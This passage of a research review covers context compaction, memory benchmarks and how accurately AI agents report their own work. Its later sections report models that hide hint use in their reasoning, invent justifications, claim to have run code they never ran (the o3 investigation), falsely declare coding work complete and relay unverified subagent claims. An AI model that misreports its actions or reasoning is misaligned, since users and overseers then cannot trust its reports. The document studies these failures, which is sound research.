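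Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) report behaviour that fits this problem in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*. They tested agents on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web research questions, and recorded how often the agents answered before reaching the step limit. The scaffold cleared the agent's history every 12 turns. In some versions, it added a summary or kept the six most recent turns.

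| What the agent kept | Answered early | Accuracy of early answers | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier turns | 29.3% | 56.0% | 25.0% |
| A summary | 63.7% | 37.4% | 27.7% |
| Six recent turns | 30.9% | 61.0% | 29.3% |
| A summary and six recent turns | 30.8% | 63.3% | 28.1% |

The agent with only a summary answered early more than twice as often as the agent with no record of earlier turns, and a larger share of its early answers were wrong. It gave about 40 wrong early answers per 100 questions, compared with 13 for the agent with no record. Its overall score was still slightly higher because it also gave more correct answers.

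Wan and colleagues hypothesize that errors in the summary misled the agent. The scores can't show whether the summaries presented guesses as facts or just gave the agent enough material to attempt an answer. The last row offers some support for their hypothesis. When the agent also had six turns of its original history, it answered early no more often than agents without a summary, and its accuracy rose to 63 percent.

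### Why task scores can hold up

An agent can lose much of its record and still do its job well. Besides ProgramBench, Salle and colleagues used PaperBench, in which agents reproduce machine learning papers, and PostTrainBench, in which they train a small language model. They varied how often the agents compacted by setting the threshold at values from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same on PaperBench and ProgramBench at every compaction threshold, although GPT-5.4 compacted far less often at the highest threshold, averaging only two compactions per run, than at the lowest. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on PaperBench when it compacted often, scoring 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more. Its ProgramBench scores stayed roughly level, even though its summaries lost nearly all the rules. Results on PostTrainBench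 varied too much to support a conclusion. The fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, rarely compacted.

Salle and colleagues explain this by where the information is stored. The code an agent writes stays on disk, so after compaction the agent can open the files, run the program and see what still fails. An instruction the user typed once exists only in the conversation. If the summary omits it, the agent can't recover it from the files. A benchmark that scores the finished files will therefore miss this loss.

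The files also don't show which fixes the agent tried and abandoned, whether the user approved a step, or why the agent chose one design over another. An agent could therefore produce an excellent program and still give a poor account of how it made it.

Scores look less stable as compactions increase if breaking a rule is penalized. Salle and colleagues rescored ProgramBench and PostTrainBench, giving zero to every run that broke a rule. Runs with no compactions then scored 0.03 below the average for their task, while those with 32 or more scored 0.28 below. The ordinary scores stayed within 0.07 of the average regardless of the number of compactions. But runs with more compactions are also longer, which gives the agent more chances to break a rule, so this doesn't show that compaction caused the lower scores.

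Some questions depend on nearly the whole history. Salle and colleagues cite a comparison in which an agent with compaction scored 70.5 on a web research test but 0.1 on a task that required almost every line of the input. The question "What did you change today?" can be closer to the second task, because a complete answer may draw on events throughout the session.

These studies mostly measure what the record contains and what agents do next. Wang and colleagues, Salle and colleagues, and Min and Chen did not measure whether agents described their own work accurately after compaction. The quality of a summary doesn't determine that accuracy, because a model could avoid a false report by saying that it doesn't know when its summary is poor, or could misreport the contents of a good one. The URL test of Anthropic's compaction service came closer to measuring accuracy, but it allowed only yes-or-no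 answers.

In another test, the company Bud Ecosystem evaluated its own compaction software (VG and PS, 2026, *Bud ContextCompact 2.0*). The researchers replayed 42 recorded sessions and asked models questions whose answers they had planted in the history. The models answered from the full history, the history with older turns cut off, or the software's compacted version.

| Model | Full history | Older turns cut off | Compacted |
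|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 54.4% | 51.5% | 57.7% |
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 17.6% | 24.7% | 33.5% |

The smaller model clearly did better with compaction than with the full history, but the difference for the larger one could be chance. A much larger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, answered 59.2 percent of questions correctly from the full history and did about equally well after compaction. A shorter record can therefore improve recall in a small model that handles long inputs poorly.

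Besides using summaries, the software searches for earlier passages and places them near the question, which probably helps. A planted fact is also easier to check than an account of what an agent did and why, so these percentages don't measure how accurately the models would describe their own work.

### Storing constraints separately

Wang and colleagues tried two ways to keep constraints from disappearing. The simpler one added a sentence to the plain summarization prompt telling the model to preserve every constraint that should still apply. In the chat histories, retention rose from 1.3 to 24.8 percent for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3 to 37.6 percent for Qwen3-30B, so more than 60 percent of the constraints still disappeared with either model.

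In the other method, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives and decides whether it contains a lasting instruction. If so, the software adds the instruction to a separate list, which the summarizer never rewrites. After each compaction, the software places the list below the summary.

| Histories | Constraints kept by summaries | Constraints kept by the list | Obedience with summary only | Obedience with the list |
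|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

The first and third columns of numbers are averages over all the methods except GPT-5.4-mini. The list needs no extra training, and processing a chat history of 100,000 tokens took at most 13 seconds.

The list also helps with self-report because it records where each instruction came from. The small model extracts instructions only from the user's messages and quotes a short piece of the message as evidence for each one. An agent that can see the quotation could tell the user what she asked for, in her own words.

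The results may be harder to match in ordinary use. The 15 test constraints were clear and self-contained, while real users often hint at conditions or change them. The method, as the paper describes it, adds new constraints and skips duplicates but has no step for removing one the user has withdrawn, so an old "don't delete anything" could stay on the list after the user has given permission. An agent can also break a constraint that is still visible to it, as the 13 deletions after the restated instruction show.

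### Removing entries without a source

Min and Chen's remedy deletes entries instead of adding them. After the summarizer finishes, Jev scores each entry on whether it has a source, and the software removes those that score below 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged. The researchers ran every task three times and measured the share that the agent completed in all three runs.

| Test and model | Full history | Summary | Summary after removal |
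|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6% | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8% | 55.4% | 62.5% |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8% | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6% | 74.7% | 76.8% |

OfficeBench tests office work with documents, spreadsheets and email. Removing unsupported entries helped in all four settings, though by only two tasks out of 95 in the last. Average success across single runs rose by between 1.1 and 5.3 points in three settings and fell by one point in the fourth. This is better evidence that unsupported entries can mislead an agent than the traced failures are, because the summarizer and the agent stayed the same and only the entries changed.

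A model's own check on its summary is a weak safeguard. When the model that wrote the summary also judged its entries, the results were worse in three of the four settings than when no entries were removed. The model was also less consistent than Jev. Over five rounds of the same questions, it changed its verdict on 8.6 percent of entries, compared with 2.1 percent for Jev.

Removing unsourced statements makes the record more factual but less complete. The software kept at least 84 percent of decisions and 92 percent of exact identifiers, but no more than 13 percent of pending user requests. This was safe in the experiments because the user's only instruction stayed in view. In a longer conversation, the same rule could delete an instruction such as "ask before deleting" because no tool output supports it. Min and Chen acknowledge that earlier user messages would have to count as sources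 in such sessions, which they haven't tested.

Removing notes sometimes hurt performance even with the instruction in view. In one task, the software deleted a correct note that limited a text message to newly registered recipients. GPT-5.6 Luna worked out the limit again from the user's request, but MiniMax-M3 did not and failed in two of three runs.

Removal also can't catch entries that have a source but draw the wrong conclusion from it. For example, the misleading line about config.py in the invoice session would probably remain.

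### Saving the transcript to disk

Saving the full transcript to a file did not improve task scores in Salle and colleagues' experiments. On PaperBench, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well with a saved transcript as with an ordinary summary. GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 0.24 with the transcript, down from 0.38 with the summary.

The likely reason is that the agents could recover most of what they needed for these tasks from their own code, so they had little need for the file. A question such as "Did any test fail today?" would give an agent a reason to search the transcript, but task scores don't measure how much the transcript helps with such questions.

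## Tests of recall across stored conversations

A recall benchmark tests whether a system can answer questions about old conversations. Researchers write a long series of conversations that contain known facts, pass them to a memory system one at a time, and then ask questions. The system has to answer from what it stored and can retrieve.

### How LongMemEval works

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 500 questions that researchers still use. Each question comes with its own conversation history, in which a simulated user reveals the relevant facts in passing. For example, a user who has bought a car asks for help with car insurance instead of announcing the purchase. The researchers scattered these conversations among unrelated ones, so that each history runs to about 115,000 tokens in the shorter of two standard versions. A language model marks the answers and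 agreed with human experts more than 97 percent of the time.

Two groups of questions are most relevant to self-report. Fifty-six are about what the assistant said in an earlier conversation, like "Which hotel did you recommend in May?" Another 30 are questions with a false premise, like one asking for the name of a user's dog when the user has only mentioned a cat. The history contains no answer to these, so the system should say it doesn't know.

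In August 2024, Wu and colleagues asked ChatGPT 97 of the questions after short histories of three to six conversations. ChatGPT running GPT-4o answered 58 percent correctly, compared with 92 percent when GPT-4o could read the whole history. They found that ChatGPT tended to overwrite important details as the chats went on. These results apply to ChatGPT's saved memory feature as it worked in 2024, which OpenAI has since replaced for many users.

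### Results from 2026

Many memory systems turn conversations into summaries, short facts or linked notes. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six of these systems with a plain search over the original messages. Qwen3-30B, a mid-size open model, wrote all the answers. The tests were LongMemEval and BEAM-100K, which has 400 questions about 20 long conversations and gives partial credit.

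| What the model received | LongMemEval | BEAM-100K |
|---|---|---|
| The full history, up to 100,000 tokens | 22.2% | 24.4% |
| Search results from all messages | 78.0% | 56.0% |
| Search results from the user's messages only | 72.0% | 55.9% |
| Entries from the best memory system | 64.0% | 53.9% |
| Entries from the worst memory system | 46.4% | 29.0% |

The plain search did better than all six systems, but with a weaker search model its score on LongMemEval fell to 63.2 percent, just below the best memory system. The very low scores for the full history are specific to the model that answered the questions. Given the full history, GPT-4o scored between 61 and 64 percent on LongMemEval in 2024 and had the highest overall score on the 150-question *EngramaBench* (2026).

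Zhou and colleagues also broke down the LongMemEval results by question type, limiting the retrieved text to 1,000 tokens. The table gives the best result from three versions of the plain search and the best from the six memory systems.

| Type of question | Questions | Search | Memory system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user said in one conversation | 64 | 98.4% | 90.6% |
| What the assistant said in one conversation | 56 | 96.4% | 92.9% |
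| Facts that changed | 72 | 88.9% | 79.2% |
| Facts spread over several conversations | 121 | 74.4% | 69.4% |
| No answer in the history | 30 | 70.0% | 76.7% |

Both approaches can usually find a single statement the assistant made. But overall scores barely measure this ability, because only 11 percent of the questions test it. A system can therefore score well without keeping any of the assistant's replies. The search over the user's messages alone scored 72 percent, and LightMem, the best of the six memory systems on LongMemEval, also builds its entries only from the user's messages.

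### Extraction, updating and retrieval

Suppose a user mentions in March that her sister lives in Leeds and in June that her sister has moved to York. If an assistant gets the sister's city wrong in September, it may never have stored the move, which is an extraction error. It may have stored Leeds and failed to replace it, which is an updating error. Or York may be stored but missing from the search results, which is a retrieval error.

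*HaluMem* measures extraction and updating separately. The researchers used language models to write the lives of 20 simulated users, who each had about 1,500 exchanges with an assistant. They listed 14,948 facts for a memory system to store and compared the list with the system's entries after each conversation. They also asked 3,467 questions, and GPT-4o wrote and marked the answers.

| System | Facts stored | Accuracy of entries | Updates made correctly | Updates missed | Answers correct | Answers wrong | Unanswered |
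|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74% | 60% | 62% | 37% | 67% | 15% | 18% |
| Zep | not measured | not measured | 47% | 52% | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| Supermemory | 42% | 61% | 16% | 82% | 54% | 22% | 24% |
| Mem0 | 43% | 61% | 26% | 74% | 53% | 19% | 28% |
| Memobase | 15% | 32% | 5% | 94% | 35% | 30% | 35% |

The systems rarely made a wrong update, but most missed more than half of the updates they should have made. Often they had never stored the original fact, so they had nothing to update. MemOS scored highest, but several of the people who created the benchmark also developed MemOS, so an independent test would be stronger evidence for its lead.

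*HaluMem* has no separate score for retrieval, but Zhou and colleagues isolated it on BEAM-100K. They bypassed the search and gave the answering model exactly the entries that came from the relevant messages. With entries from MemoryBank and A-Mem, the model did nearly as well as it did with the original messages, but it scored 21 to 22 points lower with even the best real search. With entries from the other four systems, it did much worse than with the original messages even without search errors, which suggests that those systems had lost information when they built their entries.

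Newer systems store facts more reliably. *MemReader* (2026), by the system's developers, reports that one version extracted 97 percent of the facts in the same test and made 95 percent of the updates correctly. MemOS still gave the most accurate answers. A model can also misuse an entry it receives. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), 61 to 62 percent of the errors with three memory systems came after the search found the right memory. *MemOps* (2026), a successor to HaluMem with some of the same authors, tests whether systems detect, carry out and apply each memory operation.

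### Twelve conversations and five search results

Suppose a user has discussed her sore knee with an assistant in twelve conversations, and a search of those conversations returns five passages, each from a different conversation. If she asks whether they have talked about her knee, the assistant can say yes and quote an example. If she asks how many times, it can only say "at least five". "Five times" would be wrong, because the search limits how many passages it returns and left out the other seven conversations.

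She then asks, "Did you ever tell me to see a doctor?" The assistant did, in one of the twelve conversations. Researchers measure this kind of search with recall at k, the share of relevant passages that appear among the top k results:

recall at 5 = (relevant passages in the top five) / (all relevant passages)

With one relevant passage in each conversation about her knee, recall can't exceed 5/12, or 42 percent. If the ranking didn't depend on the advice about a doctor, the chance of missing that advice would be 7/12, or 58 percent. The word "doctor" in the question should make a miss less likely, but if the passage isn't retrieved, the assistant still has no grounds to say "I never told you that."

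*LINE Conversation History Retrieval for Personal Memory RAG* (2026), a small case study of one person's chat history, shows a similar problem. Recall at 5 was 0.79 for questions about a named person or thing and 0.35 for questions about habits, roles or long-running activities. For 8 of the 17 questions in the second group, the top five results contained none of the main evidence. One remedy is to search differently when a question calls for a count. In *HingeMem* (2026), a model first classifies the question and puts counting and listing in a category that needs broad coverage.

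A similarity search returns its closest matches even when nothing relevant is stored. *Synthius-Mem* (2026) points this out and proposes storing only facts that someone stated, arguing that an empty result would then be a strong sign that the question has a false premise. That inference holds only if the store is nearly complete. The systems in the HaluMem table stored between 15 and 74 percent of the facts, so an empty result could easily mean that the system had failed to store the relevant fact.

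An assistant that replies "I have no record of that" may not have searched its memory at all. In *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026), agents that could decide whether to search used their memory in an average of only 57.3 percent of sessions with the more advanced systems. *REMORA* (2026) describes a voice assistant with a more cautious reply, "that memory is not available".

### Admitting a missing record or inventing one

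When the systems in the table failed on HaluMem questions, 41 to 49 percent of the failures were wrong or invented answers, and the rest were questions left unanswered. Some of the wrong answers probably came from faulty memory entries, so these figures don't show how often the model made something up because it had no record.

*Ground Truth First* (2026) reports that the most accurate system invented the fewest answers in total, but 93.9 percent of its errors were specific wrong answers, compared with 62.7 percent for the least accurate system. When the most accurate system was wrong, users therefore rarely saw any sign that a record might be missing.

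Memory systems did better than plain search when the history contained no answer. They got 23 of 30 such questions right on LongMemEval, against 21 for plain search, and 76 percent against 61 on BEAM-100K. This may be partly because they find less. SimpleMem did best on these questions in LongMemEval, but its original configuration had the lowest overall score there. A system that answered "I don't know" to everything would get full marks on these questions. *REMORA* therefore recommends separate counts of refusals when the memory exists and invented answers when it doesn't.

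LoCoMo, another widely used benchmark, has 446 adversarial questions that test whether a system accepts a false premise, but some published scores leave them out. *GRAVITY* (2026) excludes them and reports accuracy on the other 1,540 questions. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) also uses only 1,540 questions, in the same four categories. Both papers also use LongMemEval, but it has only 30 questions with no answer in the history.

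### Mistaking the assistant's words for the user's

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, tested whether agents distinguish their own suggestions from what a user has agreed to. In one of their 160 scenarios, an agent offers to decline future sales pitches without asking the user first. The user accepts in one version of the history and ignores the offer in another. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the agent should decline it if the user accepted the offer, but ask the user if they ignored it.

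Across four models and four memory systems, agents made the right choice in both versions at most 23 percent of the time. Two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, had recorded 86 to 100 percent of the ignored proposals that remained in memory as confirmed information or facts about the user. If the user later asked why her agent had turned down a pitch, it could answer that she had told it to and cite a stored entry as support.

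Even with the full history of the original conversations, the four models were right in both versions only 3 to 14 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues then added a separate list of who proposed each arrangement and whether the user accepted it, along with a check before important actions. Success with the full history rose from 6 to 56 percent for one model and from 13 to 49 percent for another.

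*HaluMem* includes a related test in which the assistant mentions a false detail and the user doesn't respond to it. MemOS, which stored the most true facts, also stored 55 percent of these false ones. Memobase stored only 19 percent, but it stored little information overall. Adding irrelevant conversations to the history raised the figure for MemOS to 71 percent.

Models can confuse who said what even when they have the conversation in front of them. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested six open models on pairs of words. The user supplied the second word in some pairs and the model supplied it in others. When later asked where each word came from, without feedback, the models attributed 76 percent of the user's words to the user, but also 62 percent of their own words. Their confidence did not track their accuracy. The models were from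 the Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 families, so newer ones may do better.

A shared store can also mix up different people. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) combined ten conversations in one store, including some whose speakers shared a name. For questions about those speakers, 54 percent of the prompts contained a fact from someone else's conversation. Filtering by conversation partner reduced this to 30 percent.

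### From facts about users to the system's own history

Most of these benchmarks test recall of facts about a person. The conversations in LoCoMo are between people, so they contain no assistant statements for a system to recall. The facts in HaluMem describe the user's traits, experiences and relationships. Chen and colleagues reviewed 34 benchmarks and found only two that test whether a system can identify who said something or where it came from.

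Assistants probably fail in the same ways when asked about themselves. A missing entry or an incomplete search limits what the assistant can answer, whether the question is about the user's sister or the assistant's own advice. The error rates may differ, because many systems keep facts about the user and discard what the assistant said. LongMemEval's 56 questions about the assistant come closest to testing self-report, but they cover only what it said, not what it did or why.

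Newer benchmarks cover the agent's side more fully. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026) has 451 questions about records of agents working on the web, with histories of 25 million to 115 million tokens. It tests whether an agent has learned how a website or workflow behaves, so an agent could do well without giving an accurate account of its own actions. *DyadMem* (2026), built from chats over several days, labels the agent's methods and knowledge separately from facts about the user. The separate labels let researchers check whether a memory system that remembers the user well also records the agent's part in the work.

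## Experiments on self-report when the conversation is still in view

A model can misstate why it gave an answer, claim an action it never took, or disown its own words even when the whole conversation is in its context window. Researchers have tested for each of these problems in these conditions.

### An explanation of addition

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, computes some of its answers. They built a more readable stand-in for the model out of 30 million "features", units that each respond to a pattern such as "a number ending in 6". They then mapped how these features influence one another to produce an answer.

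For the sum 36 + 59, the map contained two paths that ran in parallel:

1. One path estimated the size of the answer. It combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" and arrived at a sum near 92.
2. The other path worked out the last digit. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

Together, the two paths give 95. When the researchers asked how it got that answer, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but it doesn't match the two paths in the map.

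The sum and the answer were only a few words back, so the model still had the full record. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch between the model's explanation and its actual method to how it learned each skill. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through a separate process that gave it no insight into its own method.

The stand-in is an imperfect copy of the model. The researchers say their maps give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. But they also checked some features in the model itself. In one test, the model had to predict a publication year from a journal's volume number and founding date. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

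An agent with a full transcript could make the same kind of mistake about its own work. If the user in the invoice session asked the agent why it kept line 31, it could give a reason that any programmer might give, whether or not that reason affected its decision.

### Hints that models use without mentioning

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tests whether the working that reasoning models write before they answer is a reliable record of their reasons. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. Some hints were right and others were deliberately wrong. The researchers then selected the cases in which the model had used the hint and checked whether its working mentioned it.

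Claude mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and R1 39 percent. When the hint included a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer, the figures were 41 percent for Claude and 19 percent for R1. The reasoning that left out the hint was on average substantially longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't due to brevity.

In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to do this in more than 99 percent of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time. Instead, their reasoning often contained an invented argument for the wrong answer. Anyone who later read that reasoning to learn why the model chose its answer, including the model itself, would find a false explanation, even though none of the text was missing.

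When the researchers trained Claude to rely more on its reasoning in hard mathematics and coding problems, it mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28 percent on one set of exam questions and 20 percent on another.

The results may exaggerate the problem for agents. Anthropic notes that the models could answer these questions without writing out their reasoning, and that on harder tasks a model might have to reveal its real reasons. Both models also date from early 2025 and are several generations behind the current ones.

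*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found a similar gap using ordinary questions with no planted hints. The paper treats it as a warning sign when a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. For example, a model might answer yes to both "Is this river longer than that one?" and "Is that river longer than this one?" Reasoning models did better than others but were still not entirely faithful.

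*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) comes closer to an ordinary self-report, because its researchers changed the model's reasoning and tested whether the model would report the influence. They inserted a fragment telling the model to leave an expected item, such as Einstein, out of its answer. Some fragments gave a mild reason, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name, and others gave an extreme one, such as hatred of humans. As the title says, the inserted text affected the answers, but the models didn't report this.

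A model's reasoning trace can be accurate but incomplete. *Lie to Me* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from "monitorability", citing evidence that a model's reasoning can appear faithful and still omit key factors. A user who asks "Why did you skip that test?" needs an answer that includes those factors as well as being true.

### Questions about habits

Users also ask models what they usually do, for example "Do you check with people before deleting things?" *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' answers to such questions with their actual behaviour. When researchers described a situation and asked a model directly how it would behave, its answers had a correlation of only +0.04 with what it did, where 0 means no predictive value and 1 means perfect prediction.

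| Form of question | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| How the model itself would behave | +0.04 |
| How AI assistants in general would behave | +0.16 |
| Which of two situations would bring out more of the behaviour | +0.22 |

The models also understated harmful behaviour, admitting less of it when asked about themselves than when asked about assistants in general. The paper concludes that whatever useful signal remains is probably about AI assistants in general rather than the particular model. An agent's statement that it always asks before deleting is therefore poor evidence that it asked on a particular occasion.

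### The o3 investigation

In April 2025, the research lab Transluce published an investigation of a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. This version had no tool for running code, but it often told users that it had run Python programs, and it defended these claims when they questioned it. In one conversation, it claimed to have used its own laptop. In another, after a user showed that a number it had given as prime was not prime, it attributed the error to a copying mistake.

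The investigators suggested several causes. One was that training that rewards correct answers may also reward confident claims that a grader can't check. Another was that OpenAI's software removed the reasoning text between turns. When a user asked how o3 had reached an answer, its context contained the answer but not the reasoning behind it, so the model may have invented a plausible method instead of reporting that it couldn't tell.

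Transluce presented this as a hypothesis and didn't test it by restoring the reasoning, which OpenAI kept hidden from outsiders. The closest test is the Hangman experiment by Baldelli and colleagues, in which other models became far more consistent once they could keep their reasoning. Missing reasoning can therefore cause false reports about a hidden choice. It explains claims about running code less well. No code had run, so the reasoning couldn't have contained a record of a run, and removing the reasoning later can't have caused a claim made in the same reply.

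### False reports of finished work

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites the o3 investigation as one of several that found models claiming actions they never took. It also cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58 percent of the misalignment episodes. This percentage doesn't show how many sessions contained a false report.

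More detailed evidence comes from *AgentSWE* (2026), in which coding agents build or improve other agents and then report on their work. The researchers compared each final report with the run's record and found nine that the record did not support. Three of them show how different the errors can be.

| Agent | What it reported | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Its final program produces the required reports for both test cases | The delivered file differs from every version the agent ran |
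| Qwen3.6 | Its web research agent is validated, and all the citations resolve | One round earlier, the judge had found no matching citations |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Two tasks scored zero in every round | One of the two had scored 36 and 22 |

The first error may come from outdated evidence. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a single report can combine several steps and refer to the work at different times. An agent may have tested a program, edited it and then described the test as if it applied to the final version. In the second and third cases, the agents had already received the information that contradicted their reports. Long runs may be compacted, so a shortened record could have contributed to some of these errors.

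All nine unsupported reports claimed the work was complete. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. This suggests that an agent's admission of failure is more trustworthy than its claim of success, although with only 21 such admissions, the true rate of false ones could be as high as about 13 percent.

An accurate report can still leave out most of the work. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) studied 5,851 sessions of developers using coding agents. The sessions averaged about 61 tool calls, and the agents' reports mentioned roughly one action in eleven, which is five or six per session. Someone with only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the action log.

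Few users want all 61 actions listed, so much of this omission is reasonable. Reports didn't generally resemble the agent's stated plan more than its actual work, but they increasingly did so as the two diverged. This is more worrying than the omissions because reports may be least accurate in the sessions where users most need to know what changed.

An agent may also pass on another agent's false report. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* notes that Anthropic acknowledges Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The claim is in the main agent's context, but the evidence for it may be only in the subagent's transcript.

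### Injected concepts

To describe its own work accurately, a model also has to tell which words in the transcript are its own. It could judge by style, as an outside reader would, or it might have some access to the activations behind the words. Anthropic released experiments on the second possibility in October 2025, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes them in full.

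The experiments rely on a technique called concept injection. To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the resulting list of numbers, v, to the activations h while the model processed a different text:

h′ = h + αv

Here α is the strength of the injection. The word "bread" does not appear in the text, so a model that reports it must be drawing on its activations.

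In the first experiment, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its network and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the right concept and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best settings. In 100 trials without an injection, Opus 4.1 and the other released models never reported one.

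Lindsey tested whether injections simply make a model more likely to say yes by asking unrelated questions to which it normally answers no. The injections did not increase yes answers. The explanation in the prompt did matter. When he left out the explanation and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", just 2 of 50 responses suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept.

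### Words placed in the model's mouth

Another of Lindsey's experiments is more relevant to self-report, because it tests whether a model can tell that someone else wrote part of its reply. Developers can supply the start of a model's reply, a technique called prefilling. The test had four steps:

1. Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked which word came to mind.
2. He replaced its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread".
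3. He asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident.
4. He repeated the test, this time injecting the concept of bread into the activations for the original sentence, before the forced reply.

Without an injection, the model usually correctly called the word an accident. With the injection, Opus 4.1 accepted "bread" as intentional significantly more often. It also invented reasons for having thought of bread, and in another example the invented reason was plausible enough that the model gave it confidently.

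Lindsey used 50 sentence-word pairs and several controls. One control was to inject an unrelated concept, which tested whether any disturbance would have the same effect. Injecting the matching concept after the forced word, when the model was answering the question about its intention, did not have a similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its activations from before the word appeared. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in many other Claude models.

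This qualifies the earlier example in which a developer typed the assistant's "Hello!". A model may be able to detect that a forced word is unlike what it was about to say. But "Hello!" and "Good evening" are both likely replies to a greeting, so neither would stand out. A model might also deny producing an unusual word that it did produce. The activations before a reply reflect which words are likely, but the software picks one afterward, partly at random, so those activations can't record the pick.

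Lindsey uses "introspection" only for accurate reports that depend on the internal state they describe and that the model could not have inferred from its own earlier output. An agent that finds a patch in its transcript and reports it isn't introspecting in this sense. Reading the transcript is still the better way to answer a question like "Did you change config.py?" Introspection would matter more for questions about intention, because the transcript gives less evidence about it.

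### Criticisms and replications

Other researchers have questioned what these experiments measure. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that, in its own yes-or-no tests, a general shift towards certain words could fully explain the apparent detection of injections. But when researchers used an injection to disturb one of ten sentences, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B could identify which one far more often than chance, though only when the injection was in the model's early layers.

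*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that a model may notice something odd without recognizing that the oddity is internal. The paper adds a condition that alters the prompt instead of the activations. A model that only detects anomalies would report an injection in both conditions, while one that introspects would do so only for altered activations. Lindsey's control questions rule out a general tendency to say yes but don't separate these two explanations.

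*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes an extensive replication with open models. The results depended heavily on the prompt, but some evidence of introspection remained after the controls. "Content-agnostic" means that a model detects a disturbance but can't identify the concept behind it. Success in Lindsey's experiment required naming the concept correctly, so the two groups of models may differ in their ability to identify it.

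A model's denial is also weak evidence, according to *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers injected concepts into the earlier context of Qwen-32B, an open model, then asked it about them. The model normally denied the injection, although its middle layers contained clear signs of detection that faded in the final layers. When the researchers added a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, measured sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percent.

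The model also identified the concepts better with the document. The information it recovered about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification would take log2 9, or about 3.17 bits, so even with the best prompt the model recovered only about a third of the available information.

Tests of forced replies have a similar problem with clues in the text. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a transcript in which the assistant appears to say it wants to take over the world. A model that refuses to continue may have detected the forgery, or it may be reacting to the harmful content. The researchers therefore tested changes to answers on which the model had a stable preference.

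A prompt can also draw attention to these clues. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), researchers told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that there was a 50 percent chance they had written the start of its response, and asked it to look for unnatural phrasing or an abrupt change in style. A careful outside reader could use the same clues, so a correct answer doesn't by itself show that the model had access to its earlier activations.

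### What happens to activations after compaction

These experiments kept the original text in the model's input. The model needs that text to recompute its earlier activations. If a scaffold replaces the text with a summary, the model computes activations from the summary instead.

Activations from the original session are unavailable once an ordinary summary replaces it. This is an inference from how these models work, not an experimental result. The model loses whatever ability it had to check what it was about to say at step 40, because the text of step 40 is gone. The summary can include a statement that the agent intended to keep line 31, but the model reads it as it would read a statement from anyone else. A provider's own compressed format might preserve more, but outsiders can't tell.

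Removing only the reasoning text could have a similar effect, though Lindsey's experiments didn't test this. The model wrote its reply with the reasoning in view, so the same reply without that reasoning produces different activations. A choice that followed naturally from the reasoning could then look unlikely, and the model might disown a deliberate decision.

### Training a model to confess

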